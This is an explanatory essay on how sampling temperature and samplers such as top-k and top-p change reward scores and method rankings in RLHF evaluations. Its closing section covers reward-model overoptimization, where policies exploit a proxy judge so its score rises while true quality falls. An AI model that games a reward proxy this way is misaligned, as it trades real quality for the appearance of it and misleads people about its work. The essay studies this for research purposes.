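The derivative of q(y)^a with respect to a is q(y)^a log q(y). Applying the quotient rule gives

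dM/da = E[r log q] − E[r] E[log q] = Cov(r, log q),

where E is the average over responses sampled at that temperature. Cooling raises the mean reward if likelier responses score higher and lowers it if they score lower. Adding a constant C(x) to every score for the prompt changes nothing, since a constant has no covariance with anything.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) links the gain from this kind of sharpening to the same covariance. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the derivative as a theorem.

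The four-token example from the first section, with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, shows how this works. Here we treat each token as a complete response and give it a reward.

| Rewards for tokens 1 to 4 | Mean at T = 0.5 | Mean at T = 1 | Mean at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.84 | 2.49 | 2.08 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.28 |

In the first row, the most likely token is also the best, so lowering the temperature raises the mean reward. The covariance at temperature 1 is 0.62, which is the rate at which the mean rises there as 1/T increases. In the second row, the rewards are reversed, so lowering the temperature lowers the mean. In the third row, the best token is the second most likely. Lowering the temperature takes probability away from it, and raising the temperature gives probability to the two worthless tokens, so the mean is highest at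 an intermediate temperature.

Xiao and colleagues found this kind of variation in mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. For such problems, the derivative with respect to 1/T is P(1 − P) × gap, where P is the chance of a correct answer and the gap is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. With P at 0.5 and a gap of 2, the chance of a correct answer rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of 1/T. The gap changes as the temperature falls and can change sign.

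One experiment sampled a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 20 problems, raising whole-response probabilities to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Accuracy was highest at 16 for one problem, reached 100% at 2 for another, and peaked in between for others. The best single power for all 20 problems was 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. Its accuracy was still 13 percentage points lower than using the best power for each problem would have given.

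The slope of the mean reward is the average of the slopes for each prompt. Prompts contribute unequally because the same temperature changes some output distributions much more than others. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows that for small changes from temperature 1, the KL divergence from the original distribution q is about (a − 1)²/2 times the variance of log q for that prompt, where a is the inverse temperature. At the same temperature, a prompt with four times the variance therefore has about four times the KL divergence.

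### Why the +0.38 does not settle the matter

The identity makes Tan and colleagues' results look stranger. If q is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, then log q equals log p plus r/β plus a constant, and so

Cov(r, log q) = Cov(r, log p) + Var(r)/β.

The last term is never negative. If responses that are more likely under the starting model also score higher, both terms are positive and lowering the temperature must raise the score. The single-response correlation was positive, at +0.38, but the corpora sampled at higher temperatures scored higher.

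One possible reason is that the +0.38 pools responses to 1,000 different prompts, while the identity applies to responses to the same prompt. In an invented example with two prompts, the first has responses with log-probabilities of −10 and −12 and scores of 2 and 3. The second asks for longer responses, which have log-probabilities of −40 and −44 and scores of −1 and 0. The correlation between log-probability and score across all four responses is +0.91, but the less likely response to each prompt scores higher, so raising the temperature would increase the average score on both. Differences between prompts in response length and in the constant C(x) can easily produce such a pooled correlation.

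That could explain the result only if the relationship between score and log p within prompts were negative enough to outweigh Var(r)/β. Tan and colleagues do not report a correlation within prompts, although their data has two responses to each prompt at every setting.

It's also possible that the assumptions don't hold. RLHF training only approximates the solution the formula describes, so log q may not contain the full r/β term. No standard software applies temperature to whole responses, either.

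### Temperature applied token by token

Software applies the temperature and rescales the probabilities at every token, because a language model cannot list every possible response. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the result is generally different. With token-by-token temperature, the probability of a response is

q(y)^a / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_n),

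where each Z is the rescaling factor at one step. Whole-response temperature divides every q(y)^a by the same number. Here the divisor depends on the words written so far, so it differs from one response to another.

The difference can reverse the effect of temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model starts its response with token A 40% of the time and then always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with token B and continues with one of four equally likely endings. The A response then has a probability of 0.40 and each B response has a probability of 0.15. If the judge scores the A response 1 and all B responses 0, the mean reward is 0.40.

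At a whole-response temperature of 0.5, every probability is squared before rescaling. The A response gets 0.16 and the four B responses get 0.0225 each, or 0.09 together, so the mean reward rises to 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. When the same temperature is applied token by token, it changes only the probabilities of the first choice, because the four endings stay equally likely. A gets 0.16 and B gets 0.36, so the mean reward falls to 0.16/0.52 = 0.31.

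*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes how whole-response sharpening generally favors tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, while low token temperature favors tokens that lead to many less likely ones. Tomihari and Sato measure the difference between two candidate tokens by how spread out their continuations are. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two sampling methods agree at the last token, where no continuations are left. They also agree in the four-token example, where each response is one token long.

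There is an exact identity for token-by-token temperature too. For a response y, take the log-probability of each token, subtract the average log-probability that the model would get at that step when sampling at the current temperature, and add up the differences. Call the total S(y). Differentiating the formula above gives

dM/da = Cov(r, S).

So cooling raises the score if the high-scoring responses are those whose tokens were likelier than average *for their position*. In the example, the A response begins with the less likely of two tokens, so its S is −0.24, while each B response has an S of +0.16. The covariance is −0.10, so cooling lowers the score. Using log q instead of S would give a covariance of +0.24, which has the wrong sign.

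A researcher who has several responses per prompt, and has saved the token probabilities, can estimate the covariance for each prompt and average the results without generating any new text. The sign of the average shows which way a small change in temperature would move the judge's score. It does not reliably predict the effect of a large change, because the covariance itself varies with temperature.

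Tan and colleagues report that the distinction mattered little in their experiment. They corrected for the step-by-step rescaling with an accept-or-reject procedure, which accepted over 95% of samples for every sampler. That rate is surprisingly high for responses of ordinary length. If the rescaling factors of two responses differ by 1% in the same direction at every step, the difference compounds to a factor of 2.7 over 100 tokens.

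### How top-k changes the effect of temperature

Top-k also rescales the kept tokens' probabilities at every step. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026) show in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* that, among all distributions that use only k tokens, top-k produces the one closest to the model's own distribution in KL divergence. That divergence is −log of the total probability the kept tokens had before rescaling.

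In the four-token example, the top two tokens hold 98% of the probability at temperature 0.5, 88% at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2. Limiting sampling to these two tokens gives KL divergences of 0.02, 0.13 and 0.31. Top-k hardly changes the policy at low temperature, because the other tokens would rarely be sampled anyway, but it changes the policy considerably at high temperature.

It can also reverse the effect of temperature on the score. The table repeats the three sets of rewards with a top-k of 2.

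| Rewards for tokens 1 to 4 | Mean at T = 0.5 | Mean at T = 1 | Mean at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.88 | 2.73 | 2.62 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1.24 | 1.54 | 1.76 |

With top-k applied, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowers the mean by 0.26 points under the first set of rewards, instead of 0.76. Under the third set, raising it from 1 to 2 increases the mean by 0.22, whereas without top-k it lowered the mean by 0.07. Here top-k has removed the two worthless tokens, so a higher temperature can only move probability from the most likely token to the best one. A finding that higher temperature helps may therefore hold only at the top-k value used.

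The identity from the previous section still applies with top-k, as long as the log-probabilities come from the truncated and rescaled model. These log-probabilities can rank whole responses differently from the original ones. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model gives one response a probability of 0.032 and another 0.024. With a top-k of 2, these become 0.063 and 0.070. The second response becomes more likely than the first because top-k removes more probability at its steps, so its tokens gain more from the rescaling.

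Noarov and colleagues also measured how temperature and k interact on a real task, running Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. At temperature 0.3, accuracy was between 83.6% and 85.1% for k = 1, 2 and 3, and those differences are within the margin of error. At temperature 1.5, accuracy depended heavily on k.

| Top-k at temperature 1.5 | Accuracy on GSM8K |
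|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% |
| 2 | 76.0% |
| 4 | 64.7% |
| 6 | 58.5% |
| 14 | 43.2% |

With k = 1 the model decodes greedily, so temperature has no effect. Each increase in k adds less likely tokens to the pool, and a higher temperature raises their chance of being sampled. All these values of k are far below the 30 and 50 in Tan and colleagues' experiment. But a single wrong token does more harm in arithmetic than in conversation, so the same setting could damage an ordinary helpful reply much less.

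### Tokens admitted per step

Top-k fixes the number of tokens the model may choose from, but most other samplers don't. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) logged how many tokens each sampler admitted at every step. They had ten models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, write 16,000 tokens of fiction from each of eight prompts. A prompted language model then scored passages on a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives the median number of tokens admitted and the average score of the opening passage.

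| Sampler | Tokens, T = 1 | Tokens, T = 1.5 | Tokens, T = 2 | Score, T = 1 | Score, T = 1.5 | Score, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Min-p keeps tokens with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature divides all logits by the same number, which scales the standard deviation and the distances to the top logit equally, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

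Top-p admits so many tokens at high temperature because raising the temperature flattens the distribution before top-p truncates it. Two tokens typically cover 90% of the probability at temperature 1, but it takes most of the vocabulary at temperature 2, where the opening passage is incoherent.

Top-k avoids that growth but still lets in too many unlikely tokens. Suppose that k is 50 and that, at temperature 1, the right next token has a probability of 95% and the other 49 share the remaining 5% equally. The chance of picking the right token falls to 66% at temperature 1.5 and 38% at temperature 2. With k = 5 and the same logits, it would still be 88% at temperature 2. A fixed k of 50 is sensible where 50 words would fit but much too large where only one does, such as in the middle of a name.

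Roush and colleagues tested this explanation with four models writing 8,000 tokens each. They chose the set of candidate tokens at temperature 1 and applied the higher temperature only afterwards. At temperature 2, this raised the average score for min-p from 2.6 to 4.6, the same as its score at temperature 1. Top-p recovered only partly, from 1.0 to 2.7, because it already keeps many unlikely tokens at temperature 1 when the model is uncertain. Top-k scored 1.4 either way, as expected, because it keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

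The order of these two operations depends on software defaults. Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp applies it last, so "temperature 1.5, top-p 0.9" describes very different policies depending on the program. A researcher comparing mean rewards should report the order along with the settings, or log the number of tokens admitted per step. Across 133 combinations of sampler setting and temperature, the typical number of tokens admitted had a rank correlation of −0.77 with judged quality.

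The collapse is not an artifact of the prompted judge. Average scores from a second judge, built by another developer, correlated at 0.92 with the first judge's. Roush and colleagues also ran six models on LongProc, a set of tasks with long structured answers that fixed rules can grade. As the temperature rose from 1 to 1.5, the score fell from 24% to 8% with top-k and from 29% to 13% with top-p.

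### Two studies that disagree about heat

Both studies used top-k with k = 50 and temperatures of 1 and 1.5. Tan and colleagues found that average reward rose with temperature, but Roush and colleagues found that quality fell sharply. The type of text may explain some of the difference, since an early mistake has more time to derail a 16,000-token story than a reply to a helpfulness prompt. When Roush and colleagues let models stop on their own in WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, the top-k score still fell between temperatures 1 and 1.5, but much less, from 6.9 to 6.5 out of 10. The top-p score fell from 6.9 to 4.4.

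The models may differ in how sharply their probabilities are concentrated. In Roush and colleagues' tests at temperature 1.5, top-p admitted a median of one token per step for Gemma-4-31B, compared with 28,000 to 143,000 for three other models. Gemma's performance as a coding agent did not depend on the sampler at that temperature. If RLHF had concentrated the Llama 2 policy's probabilities as sharply, a temperature of 1.5 would have changed its text only slightly. This is a guess, because Tan and colleagues did not count the tokens admitted.

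That could explain why the score did not collapse, but not why it rose. For the score to rise, the reward model must have given higher scores, on average over prompts, to responses whose tokens were less likely than usual. Those responses could be better, for example because the policy's most probable reply was bland, or they could exploit errors in the reward model that trained the policy. Scoring the same responses with a held-out judge would help separate the two explanations without sampling the policy again.

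## Does the winning method change with temperature?

Temperature affects some policies' scores more than others', so a comparison at a single temperature could identify the wrong alignment method as the best. Several research groups have scored the same methods at more than one temperature. The best method usually stayed the best, although its lead grew or shrank. Closely matched methods sometimes swapped ranks, and sampling error can explain some of those swaps.

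### Sweeps judged by a reward model

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model to be helpful and sampled it at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The judge was a reward model, UltraRM-13B. It served as the gold reward model, meaning that its scores stood in for people's true preferences. The study compares DPO with three alternatives:

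- RSO, which filters sampled responses to resemble those of a high-reward policy, then trains on pairs of them
- multi-step RSO, which does the filtering in several smaller stages
- an iterative form of DPO, which collects new preference labels on the model's own responses between rounds of training

Every method scored highest at a temperature of 0.7. Scores were considerably lower at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, except that RSO did about as well at 1.0 as at 0.7. Iterative DPO and multi-step RSO beat plain DPO and plain RSO at every temperature. At lower temperatures, iterative DPO's lead over multi-step RSO grew and plain RSO's advantage became less obvious.

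UltraRM, the judge, had also labeled the training pairs for both forms of DPO. The labels for both forms of RSO came from a second reward model, trained on data that UltraRM had labeled. Xiong and colleagues also used UltraRM's scores to choose which version of the DPO model to test. The ranking could therefore partly reflect how well each method learned UltraRM's preferences. As a check, they had GPT-4 compare responses to 100 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, RSO scored 53% against DPO, multi-step RSO 57% and iterative DPO 65%. This order matches UltraRM's, but the margins of error are 7 to 8 points, so only iterative DPO's lead over DPO is clear.

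Xue, Wang and Ji (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment*, found no temperature that suited every method. They trained GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) on both chosen and rejected responses, with a different signal for each. When the model answers a prompt, it gets the signal for a good response. In the older method Chain-of-Hindsight, the signal is a phrase such as "A good conversation is". In their own method, MEET, it is either a set of trained vectors or a small set of LoRA weights.

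Xue and colleagues used the same DeBERTa reward model as Pant to judge responses to 5,132 dialogue prompts and 6,343 summarization prompts. They counted two responses as tied if their scores were within about 0.2 points. MEET beat Chain-of-Hindsight on both tasks at all temperatures. At temperature 0, the LoRA version of MEET also beat DPO on both tasks, winning 48.0% of the dialogue comparisons and losing 40.8%, and winning 53.9% of the summary comparisons and losing 42.3%. As the temperature rose, DPO drew level on dialogue but fell much further behind on summaries. Xue and colleagues attribute both changes to DPO's longer responses.

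They also conclude that the best temperature differs between models. The LoRA version did best at high temperatures on summaries and at a lower one on dialogue, while the version with trained vectors did the reverse. However, their plots show MEET's lead over an opponent, not its own score. If both models used the same temperature, MEET's lead could have grown because MEET improved or because its opponent got worse. Plotting each model's mean reward, as Xiong and colleagues did, would have shown which happened.

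A ​steady lead across temperatures can still reflect a biased judge. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) introduces DRDO, a method that trains a policy using scores from an "oracle" reward model. Across several temperatures, DRDO beat SFT, DPO and a DPO variant on average 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the base model. But the same oracle also judged the outputs, so DRDO had an advantage at every temperature.

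### PPO and DPO on summaries

The best-known temperature sweep used a prompted language model as its judge. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J with PPO and with DPO to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, starting from the same SFT model. They sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1 and asked GPT-4 to compare each one with a human-written summary. Both methods did best at temperature 0, where DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the original GPT-J. DPO's win rate changed much less, so its lead grew with temperature.

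For dialogue, they tried a public PPO model and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the 2.8-billion-parameter base model.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend for PPO. They also used TL;DR, with GPT-4o mini as a prompted judge, and compared methods head to head at temperatures of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0. As the temperature fell, DPO improved and PPO got worse. Their own method, designed to tolerate errors in either its preference model or its reference model, won at every temperature. On dialogue prompts from HH-RLHF, the ranking of the methods did not change with temperature.

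The head-to-head format probably doesn't explain the conflict. PPO can appear to get worse in a head-to-head contest just because DPO improves. But in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, PPO gained more from a lower temperature than DPO did, so it should also have done better against DPO in such a contest.

Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO got worse because it was trained at temperature 1. If PPO samples only at temperature 1 during training, it never gets feedback on the different mix of responses it would produce at 0.25. DPO doesn't sample during training, so it has no training temperature.

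This is plausible, but training at temperature 1 doesn't make 1 the best temperature for testing. The KL penalty stops PPO short of the highest reward it could reach, so lowering the temperature of a fully trained policy can raise its reward further, unless high-reward responses were unlikely under the starting model (see the covariance formula in the previous section). The explanation also doesn't fit Rafailov and colleagues' PPO model, which did best at temperature 0, if that model was trained at the usual default of 1.

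Another possibility is that PPO copied more text from the posts at low temperature. Two PPO summaries printed in Xu and colleagues' paper consist almost entirely of sentences from the original post, and the judge's instructions were to prefer the shorter summary if both were clear. This is a guess, since the paper does not report how copying varies with temperature. Researchers could test the training-temperature explanation by training PPO models at different temperatures and scoring each model at all of those temperatures. If the explanation is right, each model should do best near its training temperature.

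### Six methods at 0.1 and 1.0

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found that temperature affected aligned models less than one might expect. They started from LLaMA-7B and compared SFT, PPO, DPO, ORPO, best-of-16 and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. They used a prompted language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the judge. The table gives one of their measures, the false acceptance rate, on two sets of prompts unlike the training data. This rate is the share of harmful requests that the policy answered.

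| Method | BeaverTails, T = 0.1 | BeaverTails, T = 1 | DataAdvisor, T = 0.1 | DataAdvisor, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.6% | 11.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 18.0% | 17.9% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 31.2% | 28.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 39.0% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 45.8% |
| Best-of-16 | 54.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 73.9% |
| SFT | 57.9% | 58.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |

On both sets, the six methods rank in the same order at temperature 0.1 as at 1.0. On a third set, similar to the training data, only ORPO and best-of-16 swap places.

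Best-of-16 changed the most, which is to be expected. At temperature 0, all 16 responses from the SFT model would be identical, so best-of-16 would be the same as SFT. At 0.1 the responses are still similar, and best-of-16 is only three or four points better than SFT. If the reward model's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the benefit grows as the responses become more varied. Comparisons at low temperatures therefore tend to underrate best-of-n.

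KTO did best on factuality at the low temperature, while DPO answered more factually at the high one. Raising the temperature made responses more varied and less concise but did not reduce factual accuracy overall. Janiak and colleagues suggest that temperature has little effect because alignment makes models overconfident. If a model is choosing between two tokens and the top one has a probability of 60%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that probability to 69%. If it starts at 99%, it can gain at most one percentage point.

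However, the SFT model's false acceptance rates also barely changed, even though it had no preference training, so stable scores are weak evidence that alignment caused overconfidence. Measuring the models' token probabilities would be a better test.

### A verdict that flips

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the winner depends on the temperature. The paper compares its method, also called GOPO, with GRPO, which scores each response by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average for its prompt. GOPO uses only the order of the rewards, giving the best response +2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced scores in between. GPT-5 judged the responses by picking a winner on each of five criteria, and the majority decided the overall winner.

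For Qwen3-1.7B trained on UltraChat, a dataset of chat prompts, GOPO's win rate against GRPO after 20% of training was 0.57 at temperature 0.1, 0.55 at 0.5 and 0.47 at 0.9, so a test at a single temperature could favor either method. But after 10% of training, GOPO did best at the highest temperature, with win rates of 0.51, 0.48 and 0.55 respectively.

Choi and colleagues do not state how many prompts they used to calculate these win rates, but the noise can be roughly estimated from the spread of their results. At each temperature, the win rates at the ten stages of training on UltraChat have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. About 370 prompts would be expected to give that spread if the true win rate never changed. With that much noise, the difference between two win rates has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The 10-point gap between 0.57 and 0.47 is 2.7 times that standard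 deviation.

Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time in a single comparison chosen in advance. But the paper's tables contain 56 pairs of win rates at temperatures 0.1 and 0.9, and this gap is the largest of them. If all 56 were equally noisy and independent, at least one gap this large would appear by chance about a third of the time, so the flip is probably mostly noise.

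Averaging the ten stages of training for the 1.7-billion-parameter model gives a steadier picture.

| Task | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 51.6% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| TL;DR summaries | 55.2% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

On UltraChat, the two methods are nearly tied, so a little noise can change the winner. On summaries, GOPO won more than half the comparisons at every stage and temperature.

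Temperature may still have a small effect. Across all 56 pairs, GOPO's win rate is on average 1.1 points higher at temperature 0.1 than at 0.9. The 95% interval would be 0.2 to 2.0 points if the pairs were independent, but it should be wider because many pairs come from successive stages of the same training run.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

If two policies each give one response to the same 500 prompts, and the differences between their scores on each prompt have a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error of the average difference is 2.0/√500 = 0.089. The 95% interval is then about ±1.96 × 0.089, or ±0.18. For a win rate near 50%, the standard deviation per prompt is 0.5, so the interval is about ±4.4 percentage points.

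Many reported differences are smaller than that. In Xiong and colleagues' main results, RSO's mean gold reward was 2.25 and DPO's was 2.15. With a standard deviation of 2.0, that 0.10 gap could easily be chance if they had used 500 prompts, but they used 5,000, which would narrow the interval to ±0.06. It would take about 1,160 prompts to clearly separate DPO's 61% win rate from PPO's 57% if the two sets of results were independent. Fewer would probably be enough, because both methods summarized the same posts.

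A practical advantage of reward models is that they can score many examples at low cost. Xue and colleagues compared the vector version of MEET with DPO on dialogue at temperature 0. DPO led by 4.4 points under the reward model, while MEET led by 0.8 under GPT-4. The reward model scored 5,132 examples, for a margin of error under 3 points, and GPT-4 judged 128, for a margin of error of about 16. The two results do not really conflict because GPT-4's margin of error is so wide.

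Testing whether the winner changes with temperature means comparing two leads, and the difference between them is harder to measure than either lead. Suppose method A leads by 0.25 at temperature 0.7 and by 0.10 at temperature 1.0, each with a margin of error of 0.18. Only the lead at 0.7 is clearly above zero, but that doesn't show that A's advantage disappears at 1.0. The leads differ by 0.15, with a margin of about 0.25 if the errors are independent, so A's true lead may be the same at both temperatures. For win rates, the corresponding margin is about 6 points. To show that the winner changes, a study must find A clearly ahead at one temperature and B clearly ahead at another.

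Some papers report the uncertainty in their win rates. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) plots win rates at several temperatures with their standard deviations. On a separate benchmark, its method won 20.9% of comparisons and SimPO, a rival method, won 20.8%, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.2 points. The 0.1-point gap is too small relative to those deviations to show which method is better.

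### What extra samples buy

The difference in scores varies from prompt to prompt for two reasons. One policy may really be better on some prompts than on others, which is variance between prompts. Each policy would also write a different response if sampled again, which is variance between samples. With n prompts and m responses per policy to each prompt,

variance of the average difference = (variance between prompts + variance between samples / m) / n.

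Extra samples reduce only the variance between samples. The table shows 95% intervals for two ways of splitting a total variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2.0).

| Prompts | Responses per prompt from each policy | Interval if 3/4 of the variance is between samples | Interval if 1/4 is between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | ±0.18 | ±0.18 |
| 500 | 2 | ±0.14 | ±0.16 |
| 500 | 4 | ±0.12 | ±0.16 |
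| 500 | 8 | ±0.10 | ±0.15 |
| 2,000 | 1 | ±0.09 | ±0.09 |

Generating four responses to each of 500 prompts takes as much compute as generating one response to each of 2,000 prompts, but the 2,000 prompts give a narrower interval in both cases because new prompts reduce both the variance between prompts and the variance between samples. Extra samples make sense when a benchmark has a fixed set of prompts, or when a researcher wants to know which policy is better on exactly those prompts. In the second case, only the variance between samples matters.

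How the variance splits between prompts and samples depends on temperature. At temperature 0 a policy gives the same response every time, so all the variance is between prompts and extra samples per prompt don't reduce the error. Raising the temperature usually adds variance between samples, so the points in a sweep can have different margins of error even with the same number of prompts. Two responses per prompt from each policy are enough to estimate the split. Half the average squared difference between the two responses' scores estimates a policy's variance between samples, and the sum for the two policies is the variance between samples in the formula.

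Responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Treating 2,000 responses to 500 prompts as 2,000 separate trials would give an interval of ±0.09, when the correct one is ±0.12 or ±0.16. Similarly, repeating a test on the same prompts with new random seeds shows only the variance between samples.

These intervals describe two particular sets of weights, so they don't include variation between training runs. To show that one training method is better than another, a researcher should train several models with each and see how much their scores differ.

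### Which temperature to report

Suppose two methods get these mean rewards, which are invented for illustration and have negligible sampling error.

| Temperature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Comparing policies at one fixed temperature is appropriate for a product that will always use that temperature. It is a poor basis for a general claim about which method is better, since B wins by 0.8 at temperature 1.0 but A wins by 0.2 at 0.7.

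Comparing each method at its best temperature shows how well each can do after tuning. A wins here, by 2.4 to 2.2. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO this way when they set DPO's 61% against PPO's best result of 57%. Such a comparison is fair only if both methods are tuned over the same set of temperatures. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) tested several temperatures for its own 4-billion-parameter writing model and found higher scores at 0.7 and 1.0 than at lower settings. It cites this in support of using 0.7, but the sweep did not include the models it compares its own with, which might also have gained from tuning.

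Choosing the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result. If a policy is equally good at five temperatures and the errors are independent, its highest measured score will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.09, this inflates a tuned method's score by about 0.10 points relative to an untuned rival's. The inflation is smaller if every temperature is tested on the same prompts, because the errors are then correlated. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the temperature on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another.

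The whole curve shows whether the ranking depends on temperature and roughly where it changes. In the invented example, A wins only at 0.7 and B varies much less, which matters to anyone who can't control the temperature. Averaging the curve into one number makes the result depend again on which temperatures are chosen. B has the higher average over the three temperatures here, but adding 0.6 and 0.8 could put A ahead.

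A plot of A's lead over B at each temperature, with its interval, is more useful than two separate curves. Variation in prompt difficulty widens the intervals around separate curves, but it cancels out of the lead when both methods answer the same prompts. With five temperatures, no true difference and independent errors, there is up to a 23% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero. A surprising result at one temperature is therefore worth repeating on new prompts.

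## What happens to the true score when a reward model is optimized

Choosing the temperature with the best score is a mild way to optimize a judge's score. PPO and best-of-n are much stronger, because they change or select every response to raise it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that with these methods, the quality of the responses improved at first, then declined while the reward model's score kept rising.

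### A reward model in place of human raters

Finding the peak requires true scores for a very large number of responses, and human ratings would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

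In most experiments, the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had been through SFT. Gao and colleagues optimized it against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single response, about mussels, had a gold score of −0.52. Best-of-10 gave "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

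### Where the two curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's responses with lower proxy scores. All n responses rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the rank of the best one has density n·u^(n−1), while the rank of a single response has density 1. The KL divergence is the average log of that density. For the best response, log u averages −1/n, so

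KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This holds if no two responses have the same score. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The gold scores fit a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

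The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. Their values depend on the method and the proxy.

For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The whole gain has gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. (Gao and colleagues label a plot of peak scores with α/(2β), but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

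For reinforcement learning, the slope of the true-score curve is α − β − β log d. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β·e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Suppose, with invented values, that α is 0.6 and β is 0.15 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 0.60 when d is 2, which takes an n of about 147. It then declines slowly, to 0.57 at n = 1,000 and 0.40 at n = 60,000, and it would take about 24 million responses per prompt to lose the whole gain. PPO isn't slowed in this way, since each training step can move the policy further from where it started.

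Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit above n = 1,000 was a prediction.

### Reward-model size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so the gold score peaked at a greater distance and a higher value. In the invented example, halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the peak's height. For PPO, α was nearly the same for every proxy size.

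More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating data barely helped. With 2,000 comparisons, the loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. If the result extends to smaller policies, researchers who work with small models can't assume that their policies are too weak to exploit a judge.

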